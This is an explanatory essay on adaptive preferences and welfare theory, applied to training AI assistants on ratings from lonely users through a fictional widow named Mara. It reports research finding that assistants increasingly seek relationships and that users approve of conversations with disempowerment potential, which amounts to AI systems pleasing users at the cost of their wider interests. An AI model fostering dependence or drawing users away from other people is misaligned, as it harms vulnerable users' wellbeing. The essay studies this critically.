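# Adaptive preferences and training AI assistants on what lonely users ask for

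## Lonely users, approval ratings and theories of welfare

An adaptive preference is a preference formed or changed by a lack of options, so that a person comes to want what is available or stops wanting what is not. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades over how much such preferences should count in judging how well someone's life is going. The question now matters for artificial intelligence because companies train AI assistants partly on what users approve of, and some users who have little human company approve of an assistant that offers intimacy or constant availability. Training that simply rewards this approval will produce assistants that offer more of both, whether or not those users end up better off.

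In a fictional case, Mara, a widow who is new to her town, writes to an assistant late one evening, "I don't need anyone else, stay with me." The assistant produces two candidate replies that both keep her company. Reply A also invites her back tomorrow, while reply B helps her answer a message from her sister. Mara rates A higher.

That rating may not be good evidence that A is better for her. Both replies keep her company, and they differ only in whether they lead to another evening with the assistant or to her sister. She may have found A warmer, taken B as a hint that she should go elsewhere, or be avoiding her sister for reasons she has never typed into a chat. She may also be right that she wants nobody else. The training process receives only the rating, which would be the same in each case.

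### How approval trains an assistant

To build an assistant, developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but has no particular tendency to help the person typing. Developers then adjust it, and for years they relied mainly on human judgement to do so. People score a reply or pick the better of two replies to the same message. Some are paid for this, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up.

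Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train the assistant in two steps. Developers first train a second model, called the reward model or preference model, to predict which replies people will favour, using a formula for the odds that a person picks one reply over another. The assistant then generates replies, the reward model scores them in place of people, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

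The worry about Mara's rating is really about a pattern of similar ratings and its effect on other users, since a single rating hardly changes a reward model. From many judgements, the model can learn, for instance, that people who write at night about being alone tend to prefer a reply that invites them back. If that pattern is in the data, the trained assistant will apply it to people who never rated anything, including people whose wishes are quite unlike Mara's.

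Developers no longer rely on ratings alone. They also write specifications or "constitutions", which set out how an assistant should behave, and generate synthetic training examples from them, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?*. A developer could write down the principle that an assistant should support a user's ties to other people, have a model compose conversations that follow it, and so push the assistant towards Reply B whatever Mara clicks. But somebody at the company then has to decide what is good for Mara, which the raters' choices previously decided by default.

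Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role in this stage of training, and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Mara's rating is an example, since she gives it within moments of reading, based on one exchange, and nobody asks her again six months later.

There is already some evidence that users can approve of conversations that don't serve their interests. The same researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up at above the baseline rate. The researchers leave open whether short-term ratings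 are a weak guide to what people would want on reflection or people have a robust desire to defer to an assistant. If the second explanation is right, the ratings can't be dismissed as noise.

### Loneliness, isolation and solitude

Mara's situation involves both loneliness and social isolation, which people often confuse in everyday speech. Loneliness is the painful sense of having less or poorer company than one wants. Social isolation is having few contacts, whether or not this is painful. A man with a busy office and a large family can be lonely if he has no one to confide in. A novelist who enjoys spending the winter alone in a cabin is isolated but not lonely, and this chosen solitude needs no remedy.

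The distinction between loneliness and isolation matters for what an assistant could do for someone. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, one respondent described a very isolated life due to health conditions and added, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." This person is clearly isolated, and not by choice. It is harder to tell whether they are also lonely, because the assistant may have relieved their loneliness without reducing their isolation.

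Loneliness is a gap between the company a person wants and the company she has, so it can close in two ways. Mara could make friends in her new town, or she could come to want less company. Either change would improve her answer to a questionnaire that asks how often she feels lonely, but only the first would add anyone to her life. Her message, "I don't need anyone else", may mean that she now wants no more company than she has, but a tired person who is still very lonely might equally write the same thing.

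If she means it, she now looks much like the novelist from the outside, with few contacts and no complaints. Any difference between them lies in their histories. The novelist could have had company and chose to go without it for the winter, whereas Mara lost hers and then, perhaps, stopped wanting it. The idea of an adaptive preference is meant to explain why such a history might matter.

An assistant could also narrow the gap by adding to the company Mara has, if talking to it counts as company. Whether and how much it counts depends partly on what one thinks makes a life go well.

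### Three families of welfare theory

Philosophers use "welfare" to mean what makes a life go well for the person living it, and they usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of suffering count. On that view, A is better for Mara if it gives her a better balance of pleasure over suffering across her whole life. Her rating is decent evidence of how she feels tonight but poor evidence of how she will feel next spring. According to the preference satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are fulfilled. Her rating comes closest to settling which response is better for her on this theory, since it expresses a preference directly. But Mara may have other preferences, such as not losing touch with her sister, and the theory needs some way to weigh what she wants this evening against what she has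 wanted for forty years. Objective theories hold that certain things, including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Most objective theorists would favour B because it helps keep Mara's sister in her life, and they would give her rating little weight.

The disagreement is narrower than it may seem. If A left Mara happier for years, fulfilled her lasting wishes and did no harm to her ties with other people, no one would need to choose between the theories. They come apart when A pleases her night after night, she keeps asking for it, and her sister eventually stops writing. A hedonist could accept that outcome if the evenings really are pleasant and no worse ones follow. Someone who counts only current preferences would have to accept it, provided Mara no longer cares about her sister. An objective theorist would say that she has lost something,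 even if she never misses it. (The capability approach, which asks what real opportunities a person has, shares this distrust of contentment.)

Objective theorists have their own difficulty in saying whether an assistant's company is an instance of the good they call friendship. A respondent to the Elon survey thought it fell short: "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." The respondent pointed out that an assistant gets no self-worth from how a user feels about it. This objection doesn't depend on how the conversations feel. If it is right, Mara could be comforted every evening and still lack someone to whom her own care makes a difference.

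### How many people use AI for company

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write code and draft letters, but will also talk about a bad day. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are built for conversation with a character. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support commonly begins during an ordinary task on a general assistant. For example, a worker who wants help with a tense email starts to vent about the colleague, and the assistant responds with sympathy. They argue that public debate is largely wrong when it pictures, as it tends to, a lonely person who opens a companion app on purpose. They cite a US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which such exchanges make up about 3% of all interactions on platforms such as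 ChatGPT and Claude. The two figures are compatible because many people seek support this way, but most do so only occasionally.

British surveys had similar results. Before a trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues questioned 2,028 adults, a sample that matched the UK census (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose systems were much more common than AI designed for companionship, at 68% against 5%. *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) summarises a survey of 2,000 adults from December 2025. In that survey, 31% of regular users of language models turned to them for personal and emotional support, which included help with decisions,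 something not everyone would call company. A quarter used them at least occasionally for meaningful conversation, and a small minority used companion apps.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users" in May 2026. The label is broad, since using a chatbot to amuse oneself was enough to qualify. Of this group, 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, or roughly one in ten adult internet users. Asked whom they would generally rather talk to, 59% of the group chose friends and family and 11% chose AI. Here too, general assistants were far more widely used than companion apps. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT for some purpose and 8% had used Character.AI.

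Companion apps are still a large business. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, a study from July 2025, put their traffic at between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, with an average session of three and a half minutes. The study counts visits, however, and one devoted user can account for dozens.

Because so much of this use happens on general assistants, whatever a developer does to make its model more agreeable in general will also affect how it answers Mara. There are signs that assistants are drifting towards Reply A. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a social or emotional bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure or signs of personal investment. On a scale from 1 to 10, scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. Another AI model did the scoring, so the exact size of the rise is somewhat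 uncertain.

Estimates of how many young people use AI for company vary a great deal with the wording of the question and the age of the respondents. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that children have taken up chatbots faster than adults. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, which summarises the same research, reports that 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or as someone to talk to. The polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

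Around 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if every respondent without one used an AI companion, close to four in five companion users would still have such a friendship, so most of them are not as isolated as Mara. Companion users did report more loneliness than others, but the survey cannot show whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

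The survey's findings on scrolling through online content bear on ratings more directly than Gallup's questions about AI. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll when they feel lonely. Those who coped by scrolling found it about as helpful as others found spending time with people in person. Yet respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships showed no comparable link to loneliness. These are correlations, and scrolling is not the same as having an online friendship. Still, a developer who had only the helpfulness scores would have seen almost no difference between scrolling and spending time with people in person.

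## What makes a preference adaptive

A preference is adaptive because of how it formed, which a rating doesn't record. Suppose a woman talks to an assistant because she has no friends. If she still wants friends as much as she ever did, she has not adapted to the lack of them, however many hours she spends with the assistant.

Philosophers who have tried to define this idea precisely disagree about whether the person must be unaware of the change and whether the resulting preference must be bad for her. The term covers quite different lonely users depending on the answers.

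### Elster's fox

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them too green and fit only for louts. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story to introduce the term "adaptive preference" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), where he argued against the form of utilitarianism that judges an outcome by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he believes he can't have them. As Elster points out in the chapter "Sour grapes", this makes it hard to use the fox's preferences to justify keeping the grapes from him.

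The fox wants the grapes, finds that he can't get them, and feels an unpleasant tension. He relieves it by losing the wish, though he never decides to. Elster called this a "blind psychic process" that works behind the person's back (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*). In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) explains the fox's preference by his belief that the grapes are out of reach, rather than by the qualities of the food he can get.

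The philosopher Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration. The fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour, but he could have stopped wanting them without making any mistake. Lonely people might do either. One might decide that everybody in her new town is shallow, which may be false. Another might stop wanting company, which leaves no false belief to correct.

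Elster later gave an example closer to loneliness in *Alchemies of the Mind* (1999). Someone who has lost a lover dulls the pain by coming to see the lover as much less attractive. This spoils the good memories, because the person now feels foolish for having enjoyed those times. To get the memories back, the person has to think well of the lover again, and then the grief returns. If this is right, some adaptations are unstable. A widow who says today that her old friends were never up to much might say the opposite next month, and a single rating would record only one of those views.

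Elster contrasts the fox with people who plan their own character. For example, a man whose illness keeps him at home might see that he won't be going to dinner parties again, decide to stop pining for them, and start learning to enjoy letters and the radio. Stoics and Buddhists recommend something like this. The man's wants end up fitting his situation, as the fox's do, but he changed them deliberately and knows how he did it. Elster thinks this kind of change can be fully compatible with running one's own life.

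He also suggests some signs that distinguish the two. People in the fox's position typically disparage what they can't have, while character planners come to value what they can have more highly. People in the fox's position also tend to give up more than the situation requires, whereas planners can stop at the right point. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, finds the first contrast plausible but hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero and so no fixed level from which to say that one option sank and another rose. Ratings have the same problem. If a woman now ranks an evening with an assistant above an evening with the neighbours, nobody can tell from the ranking whether she has come to think less of the neighbours or more of the assistant.

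Colburn points out that people acquire most of their preferences without thinking about it, including the wish to eat or sleep, and nobody finds these suspect. The fox's change must therefore be suspect for some reason beyond being unconscious. Colburn proposes a narrower condition, covert influence, which holds when a process can explain a person's preference only if it stays hidden from her. In an example he borrows, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream, and each of them thinks this is because ice cream is good. Someone who learns of the trick may still want ice cream, but she will need another reason. Likewise, the fox can't sincerely go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are too high.

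Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument does not show anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Even if that is so, Colburn's condition could still help to identify sour grapes. A friend could also apply it to Mara by telling her that she may have stopped liking people because they let her down, and then seeing whether she has any other reason for avoiding them.

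### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader, who writes about poverty and the oppression of women, defines adaptive preferences by their relation to a decent life. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, her 2011 book, sets out three conditions:

- the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
- the person formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing;
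- we believe that she might change it if she examined it critically and had better conditions.

A preference can meet all three without being irrational or unconscious, and without the person disparaging what they can't have. Khader also avoids saying that the bad conditions *cause* the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. She deliberately keeps "basic flourishing" vague and minimal, and leaves the details to be discussed with the people whose lives are in question.

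Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She also has a related objection to Elster, which *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) explains with her example of adults who as children dreamed of being the best opera singer or basketball player in the world. They have adjusted to what is possible, perhaps without noticing, and this is often good. So on her view one has to look at what a person has come to prefer, not just how she came to prefer it.

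Elster's and Khader's definitions each count some preferences as adaptive that the other excludes. Suppose a man with plenty of other friends hears that his neighbours' supper club is full, and within a week he decides that the neighbours are bores, though he had always liked them. This is sour grapes as Elster describes it, but the man's basic flourishing doesn't depend on the supper club, so his preference isn't adaptive on Khader's definition.

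Suppose the man whose illness keeps him at home goes further than giving up dinner parties. Nobody has visited him for two years, so he deliberately trains himself to want no visitors at all, and he succeeds. For Elster, this is character planning. Under Khader's definition, his new preference is probably adaptive, provided that a life without visitors falls below basic flourishing and that he might want visitors again if some came.

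That proviso makes Khader's definition hard to apply to lonely people, because one must first decide how much human company a minimally good life requires. Elster's definition avoids this question, but it requires finding out whether a man's preference changed without his being aware of it, which is also hard. Both men have adaptive preferences in the broad sense, meaning that a lack of options changed what they want. Whether either of them is worse off as a result is a separate question.

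### Baber on sensible choices

Harriet Baber thinks that philosophers find adaptive preferences far too often. Many of the standard examples are poor women in India whom Nussbaum interviewed, and *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) re-examines their stories. One of them, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln for very low wages. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them, yet she didn't protest, and Nussbaum took this as a sign that she had no sense of being wronged. Baber's simpler explanation is that Jayamma saw how things went for other women like her and concluded that she had no chance of anything better. In Baber's view, she would have gladly taken a better job, but since nobody was going to offer her one, she spared herself the misery of being angry about it.

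Jayamma made a constrained choice. She took the best option she could get while still preferring one that was out of reach. Her calm does not mean that she liked the kiln.

Baber's argument relies on a distinction between preference and desire. She uses "desire" for something felt, such as a craving, and "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information. A student who has never heard of Sanskrit might sign up for Spanish even though she prefers Sanskrit in this sense. Baber says that as a dieter she no longer craves bread and cheese, but she still prefers them, because she would happily eat them if they didn't make her put on weight. She thinks the same is true of the fox, who deceived himself about what he preferred but would have jumped for the grapes at any point if they had come within reach.

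Other people have false beliefs about their options. Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum describes, stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she thought the alternative was to sleep on the street. In fact, her own family took her back when she finally left. Her preferences didn't need to change, because she had always wanted a home without beatings and went to one as soon as she learned she could. A lonely man who stays at home because he thinks the local lunch club is only for churchgoers may be misinformed in the same way.

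Baber treats a larger group of women in Andhra Pradesh similarly. They were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they did not protest until a government programme came to their village. They then demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum writes that the programme challenged entrenched preferences. Baber thinks it very unlikely that the women would ever have said they liked dirty water. On Baber's reading, they asked for these things once they learned they could get them.

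Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change under pressure. In 1973 bank robbers in Stockholm held several employees hostage in a vault, and the hostages became attached to them. One, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages refused help from officials and defended the robbers even after they were free. Unlike Vasanti, they didn't take the chance to get away, and Baber takes this as evidence that their preferences had really changed.

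Baber makes a good case that people are too quick to diagnose others with adaptive preferences. Khader would partly agree, since she warns against treating a choice as someone's considered preference when they are only making the best of a bad situation. But Baber accuses Nussbaum of speculating about what goes on in Jayamma's mind, then speculates herself by inferring from Nussbaum's description what a sensible woman in that position would think. The behaviour of the women in Andhra Pradesh also fits both readings. They might have wanted clean water all along, or they might have stopped wanting it and started again once it seemed possible.

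There is also some disagreement about whether forced choices count as adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who cannot feed her daughter and believes that the girl's survival depends on marriage to a man with money. The essay says philosophers usually count such a case as an adaptive preference, but argues that they shouldn't and that the term should apply only to psychological traits. Khader's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* similarly questions Khader's own use of the term, asking why anyone would call a preference adaptive when only the choice is regrettable and the conditions forced it.

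### Would she take the offer?

Baber's examples suggest that we can tell whether someone has adapted to lacking something or merely puts up with it by asking whether she would take it if somebody offered it. Jayamma would take the better job, so she made a constrained choice. The hostages had a chance to be rescued and didn't want it, so their preferences had changed.

The test works well when the offer is real and familiar, and when accepting it costs little. Otherwise either answer can mislead.

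Someone who says he doesn't want a thing may still accept it when it is offered. On Elster's view, a preference can adapt and then revert, so the fox might stop wanting the grapes on Monday and want them again on Thursday, when a branch breaks and brings them within reach. On Baber's view, he wanted them all week. Both views predict that he will jump for the grapes on Thursday, so his jump can't show which is right. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing what to do for the fox, since he would like the grapes either way. It matters more to someone who has only his statement on Tuesday that he doesn't want them, because the views disagree about whether that statement was true.

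A refusal is harder to interpret. Baber herself notes that people who have seen many promises go unfulfilled may not respond to a new one. If Mara turns down an invitation to coffee, she may not want company, or she may not believe the invitation is sincere.

An offer may also have a hidden drawback. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer to be subordinate to men even after small loans have given them some means of their own. It argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber can explain this satisfactorily, and that a better explanation involves social recognition. Something similar might happen on a smaller scale with loneliness. A proud woman might refuse a place in a befriending scheme because accepting it would mark her as someone who needs befriending, but be delighted if a neighbour asked her to help with a jumble sale.

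People may also be unable to judge an option they have never had. Mongin raises this against Elster, whose account requires people to rank things they know to be impossible for them. A shopper can compare goods she can't afford, but it is less clear that someone who has never had a close friend can say how much she would like one. Khader's third condition allows for her to try it first, since it concerns people who have had better conditions, but trying it may change her. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that because experiences can transform people, the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. A woman who is content alone in January and glad of her friends in July may have discovered what she wanted all along, or she may have become someone who wants friends. If she has changed,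 her answer in July is little evidence of what she wanted in January.

### Other reasons for saying no

Even a sincere, well-informed refusal leaves open where the preference came from. A lack of options is only one possible source.

A man who joins a choir for a year and finds that he dislikes it has learned something about choirs. He had the option and turned it down because of what it was like. Habit can look much the same from the outside. Mongin gives the example of a farmer who worked in the city and then went back to the country, full of nostalgia. He may know from experience that country life suits him better, or he may just be hooked on what he grew up with. Years of rebuffs can teach a person something true, that the people around her are unlikely to welcome her, but they can also leave her with the idea that friendship isn't worth having, which doesn't follow.

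The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nussbaum and Sen have in mind preferences that come from lifelong habituation. A girl whose family never let her have friends outside the house may grow up not wanting any. Unlike the fox, she never disparaged what she couldn't have, but a lack of options shaped what she wants, so her preference is adaptive in the broad sense. Habit alone doesn't make a preference adaptive in that sense. A man with a full social life can get used to chatting with an assistant at ten every night and will miss it if it stops, but his preference didn't come from a lack of people to talk to.

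In addiction, repeated use builds up a drive that the person may wish to be rid of. The fox has no craving and is pleased with himself. Someone who opens an app forty times a day, enjoys it less and less, and keeps trying to stop is in a different state from someone who has peacefully given up on people, even if the two send similar messages.

Finally, using a product can itself induce a preference. An induced preference may form even when the person lacked nothing, whereas an adaptive preference forms when her wishes change to suit something she lacked. Colburn's condition about hidden influences doesn't separate the two, because either kind of influence may work only as long as the person doesn't see it.

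### Four versions of Mara

At least four histories could explain Mara's message and her choice of Reply A, which invited her to come back, over Reply B, which helped with her sister's message.

In one of them she would gladly see friends if she had any. She has been in the town for six weeks and knows nobody there, and her sister lives four hours away. If a neighbour invited her to supper, she would accept at once. Her message is the kind of thing people say late at night when they have no other company. Her choice is constrained, but her preferences are much the same as when her husband was alive.

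In another version, she stopped wanting friends after years of rebuffs. The couples who used to invite her and her husband dropped her when he died, and a book group she tried made it clear she wasn't wanted. She now finds people tiresome and thinks she always did. If this change happened without her noticing, it is sour grapes in Elster's sense. It also meets Khader's conditions if going without friends is incompatible with basic flourishing and she might reconsider in kinder company. The offer test gives no quick result here because she would probably refuse a first invitation. It might take several months of invitations from a neighbour to find out whether she was avoiding company or only disappointment.

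Or suppose that she made friends in a walking group soon after she moved. She began to use an assistant for the paperwork that follows a death, kept talking to it, and over the following months went walking less and less. She had company when her wishes began to change, so this is an induced preference. (Researchers have begun to test whether assistants have this effect.) It would probably not count as adaptive on Khader's definition either, because she had friends and so was not living in conditions hostile to flourishing, at least as far as company goes.

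But by spring the walkers may have stopped asking her. If she then tells herself that they were dull anyway, she has started to adapt to a lack of company that she helped to bring about. Mongin describes the same pattern in people who deliberately limit their own options, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Their preferences may then adjust to those limits.

Another version of Mara has always liked solitude. Even when she was married, she wanted no more company than reading in one room while her husband watched television in another. She likes the assistant because it never drops in. She would politely decline the neighbour's supper and mean it, and a lack of options doesn't explain why. Khader's warning against confusing difference with deprivation is about other cultures, but it applies equally well to a woman with an unusual temperament. Even if Mara knows exactly what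 suits her, it doesn't follow that her town can do without a community centre. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes whether someone's preference is a good guide to her own interests from whether it is a good guide to what people are entitled to, and Mara's may be a good guide only to her own interests.

All four could rate Reply A higher. The friendless woman likes A because it is warm, and a message to her sister won't fill the evening. After years of rebuffs, she might prefer A because B points her back towards people, who have hurt her. If she has drifted away from the walking group, A continues what she has got used to. And if she has always liked being alone, B reminds her of a duty she would rather deal with in her own time. The training record would look the same in each case. She compared two replies from an assistant and was never offered an evening with a friend, so even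 a careful and honest rating doesn't show how she would have ranked one.

A follow-up question would help a little. If the company asked, "Would you like to have more friends?", the friendless Mara would say yes and the others would sincerely say no. To tell the others apart, someone would need to know what happened in their lives, in what order, and whether they would still turn down an invitation they believed was genuine. Old conversations might include some of this history, such as a mention of last autumn's walking group, but they would be much less likely to mention the dinners nobody invited her to before she first opened the app.

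## Whether satisfying an adaptive preference benefits the person

Suppose that the Mara who gave up on people after years of rebuffs has really stopped wanting friends. An assistant keeps her company every evening, she enjoys it, and she asks for nothing more. On the preference satisfaction theory, her life seems to be going perfectly well as far as company is concerned. Critics of the theory think she is missing something, and they use people like her to argue that the theory is false:

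1. Deprivation can lower or redirect what people want.
2. If welfare is preference satisfaction, someone who has fully adapted to lacking a thing is as well off as someone who has it.
3. She is not as well off.
4. So welfare is not preference satisfaction.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 makes the problem practical, since a theory that was wrong only about imaginary people would do little harm. Baber's doubts about Nussbaum's examples concern how many people have really adapted. Even if she is right that few have, the theory may still be wrong about those few.

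### People who have learned to want little

Much of this critique comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *The Standard of Living* (1985). Sen notes that a battered slave, a person broken by unemployment, a destitute person without hope, or a "tamed housewife" may want very little and get it. He thinks this shouldn't be treated like the success of someone who has always felt free to make demands. Sen also describes a poor, overworked and sick person whom religion or propaganda has made content, and finds it hard to believe that this person is doing well just because he is happy.

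Elster's fox comes to think badly of the grapes, but Sen's resigned people may value what they lack as much as ever. They no longer let themselves want it, because they have no hope of getting it and are afraid of disappointment. Sen separates valuing a thing from desiring it, so he sees nothing puzzling in a person who still values something they lack and has learned to be happy without it. A widow, for example, might say this about her marriage.

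On this view, desires are still useful as evidence, because what people want often indicates what they value. Sen objects that this evidence is biased against people who have given up hope. An official who allotted help according to how strongly people wanted it would give them the least. He also objects when economists infer that an option is better for a person because she chose it. People choose things for many reasons, including, in one of his examples, to benefit a great-aunt. Mara might pick the reply that helps with her sister's message purely for her sister's sake, and we would learn little from that choice about what is good for Mara.

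Nussbaum's argument in "Adaptive preferences and women's options" is mainly about what governments should aim at. She argues that anyone who defends standards for all countries has to treat some of the things people want as more important than others. She accepts the awkward consequence that her own standards overrule some women's preferences about their own lives, as well as men's preferences about women, since they include many things that women in the past did not want for themselves and that some women still don't pursue. A government that only ever responded to existing wishes would have no reason to open a school for girls in a village where no girl had thought of going to one. Nussbaum limits the paternalism by asking governments to provide opportunities that people are free to turn down.

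### Functionings, capabilities and Nussbaum's list

Sen rejects what someone owns as a measure of how she is doing, just as he rejects contentment and fulfilled desire. He compares two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and eats more, but also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. This person is the more undernourished of the two, and Sen thinks it obvious that he has the lower standard of living. Food matters because of what it allows people to do and be.

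Sen calls the things a person actually does or is "functionings", such as being well nourished or having a confidant. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. A novelist who chooses to spend the winter alone in a cabin still has the capability for company, because she could drive back to her friends tomorrow. In other work Sen makes the same point by contrasting someone who fasts, and could eat, with someone who starves because they can't.

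Like the amount of food on a plate, the number of people Mara knows doesn't determine whether her needs are met. Ten acquaintances may be plenty for a woman with good hearing and a car, but of little use to one who can't follow a conversation in the noisy pub where they all meet. Sen, drawing on Adam Smith, also points out that the same social capability costs more in a richer society. Visiting friends and having them round may require a car, presentable clothes, and some idea of what was on television. A pensioner in a rich country can therefore be isolated on an income that would support a busy social life elsewhere.

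Nussbaum goes further than Sen by specifying which capabilities matter most. Her list has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Affiliation covers being able to live with and towards other people, show concern for them, and take part in various forms of social life. It also covers the social conditions for self-respect, such as protection from humiliation. She gives affiliation and practical reason a special place because they shape how people exercise all the others. Affiliation affects whether a person eats alone from a tin or at a table with friends, for instance, though either meal will keep her alive.

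On Nussbaum's view, governments owe everyone a minimum of each capability, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. An assistant that gave Mara endless fun would do nothing about a shortage of affiliation. (Since Nussbaum's entry is about living with other human beings, talking to the assistant wouldn't count as affiliation without some further argument.)

Sen has declined to draw up such a list. In the 1985 lectures, he writes that the capability approach leads to a class of theories of what is valuable, rather than to a single theory. He later explained that he objects only to a single list that theorists fix for every purpose, without public discussion. For example, a survey of isolated pensioners should cover whether they have confidants, which a survey of hunger can leave out. Sen also thinks that public debate can change people's minds about what matters, and a list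 that nobody could revise would not reflect those changes.

Some lives can be compared without deciding how much each good thing in them is worth. Sen points out that a life with more of one valuable thing and no less of any other is better. So if friendship is valuable at all, Mara would be better off with a friend, provided that everything else stayed the same. But everything else rarely stays the same. If suppers with the neighbour replaced quiet evenings that she loves, she would have more of one good thing and less of another, and someone would have to weigh them.

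### Does the preference theory really count her as well off?

In its simple form, the preference satisfaction theory is closer to the critics' view than premise 2 suggests. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes a version in which each fulfilled desire adds to a person's welfare, each frustrated one subtracts from it, and stronger desires count for more. Suppose Anna wants friends with a strength of 8 and has them, which adds 8 to her welfare. When Mara wanted friends just as much and had none, her welfare was reduced by 8. Now that she has stopped wanting them, friendship neither adds to her welfare nor subtracts from it. She has gained 8 by giving up, but she is still 8 behind Anna on friendship.

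So losing a desire isn't enough to make Mara as well off as Anna. She would also need new desires that her situation fulfils, such as a fondness for her evenings with the assistant that is as strong as Anna's wish for friends. Elster's contrast between disparaging what one can't have and coming to value what one can have matters here, because only the second can make her as well off as Anna. Sen's resigned people are also badly off on this version, because they want so little that their totals are low even if they get all of it.

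Other versions are more vulnerable to the critique. If welfare were the share of a person's desires that are satisfied, or the absence of frustrated ones, giving up her unmet desires would leave Mara as well off as satisfying them. Heathwood also describes a version on which the best life for a person is the one she most wants to lead as a whole. She might prefer a life with less satisfaction. At thirty, Mara may have wanted a house full of people, quarrels included, and at seventy she may want peace. This version then needs a way to choose between the two preferences.

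The theory can also explain much of what is wrong in real cases of deprivation, because people rarely adapt to everything at once. A slave who no longer hopes for freedom still wants the beatings to stop. Heathwood gives the example of someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know he has become allergic to cherries. Eating the pie is good for him in itself, but bad for him overall because it frustrates his later desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. An evening with the assistant could be similar. Mara gets what she wants tonight, but if she also wants her sister to keep writing, a hundred such evenings may lead her sister to stop.

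A proper test of the theory requires someone who has adapted to everything but still has many strong desires. *The Desire Machine* describes such a case, in which neuroscientists alter your brain so that you want everything that actually happens. You return to your ordinary life and nothing frustrates you any more, but you lose all motivation to act because you approve of everything as it is. The theory implies that the operation is very good for you, which *The Desire Machine* takes to be clearly false.

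A defender might say that we should judge a change of desires by the desires a person had before it. Nobody who cares about her projects wants to become someone who approves of whatever happens. But nearly every change looks like a mistake by that standard, since people who stop wanting a thing stop working to get it. The standard implies that children who dreamed of being astronauts should have kept the dream. If we judge instead by the desires a person has afterwards, it is better to take up woodworking than to hope to go to Mars, because woodworking is more likely to work out. That seems sensible, but the same reasoning implies that it is better still to want only what is already the case, which brings back the problem of the machine.

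Some philosophers would approve only of changes that make a person's desires fit together better and that build on the ones she has. The operation fails this test because it is too abrupt. *The Desire Machine* replies that growing up would also fail, since an adult's desires are not just a more coherent version of a five-year-old's. The test is also too easy to pass in other cases, since a person with no desires has a coherent set. And even if the test shows that a person shouldn't have the operation, it doesn't show that her life would go worse afterwards.

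One could also count only the fulfilment of desires a person already had, so that gaining a new desire that is already fulfilled benefits nobody. The machine would then add nothing to your welfare, but it would still remove every frustration, and Mara would still be better off for no longer wanting friends.

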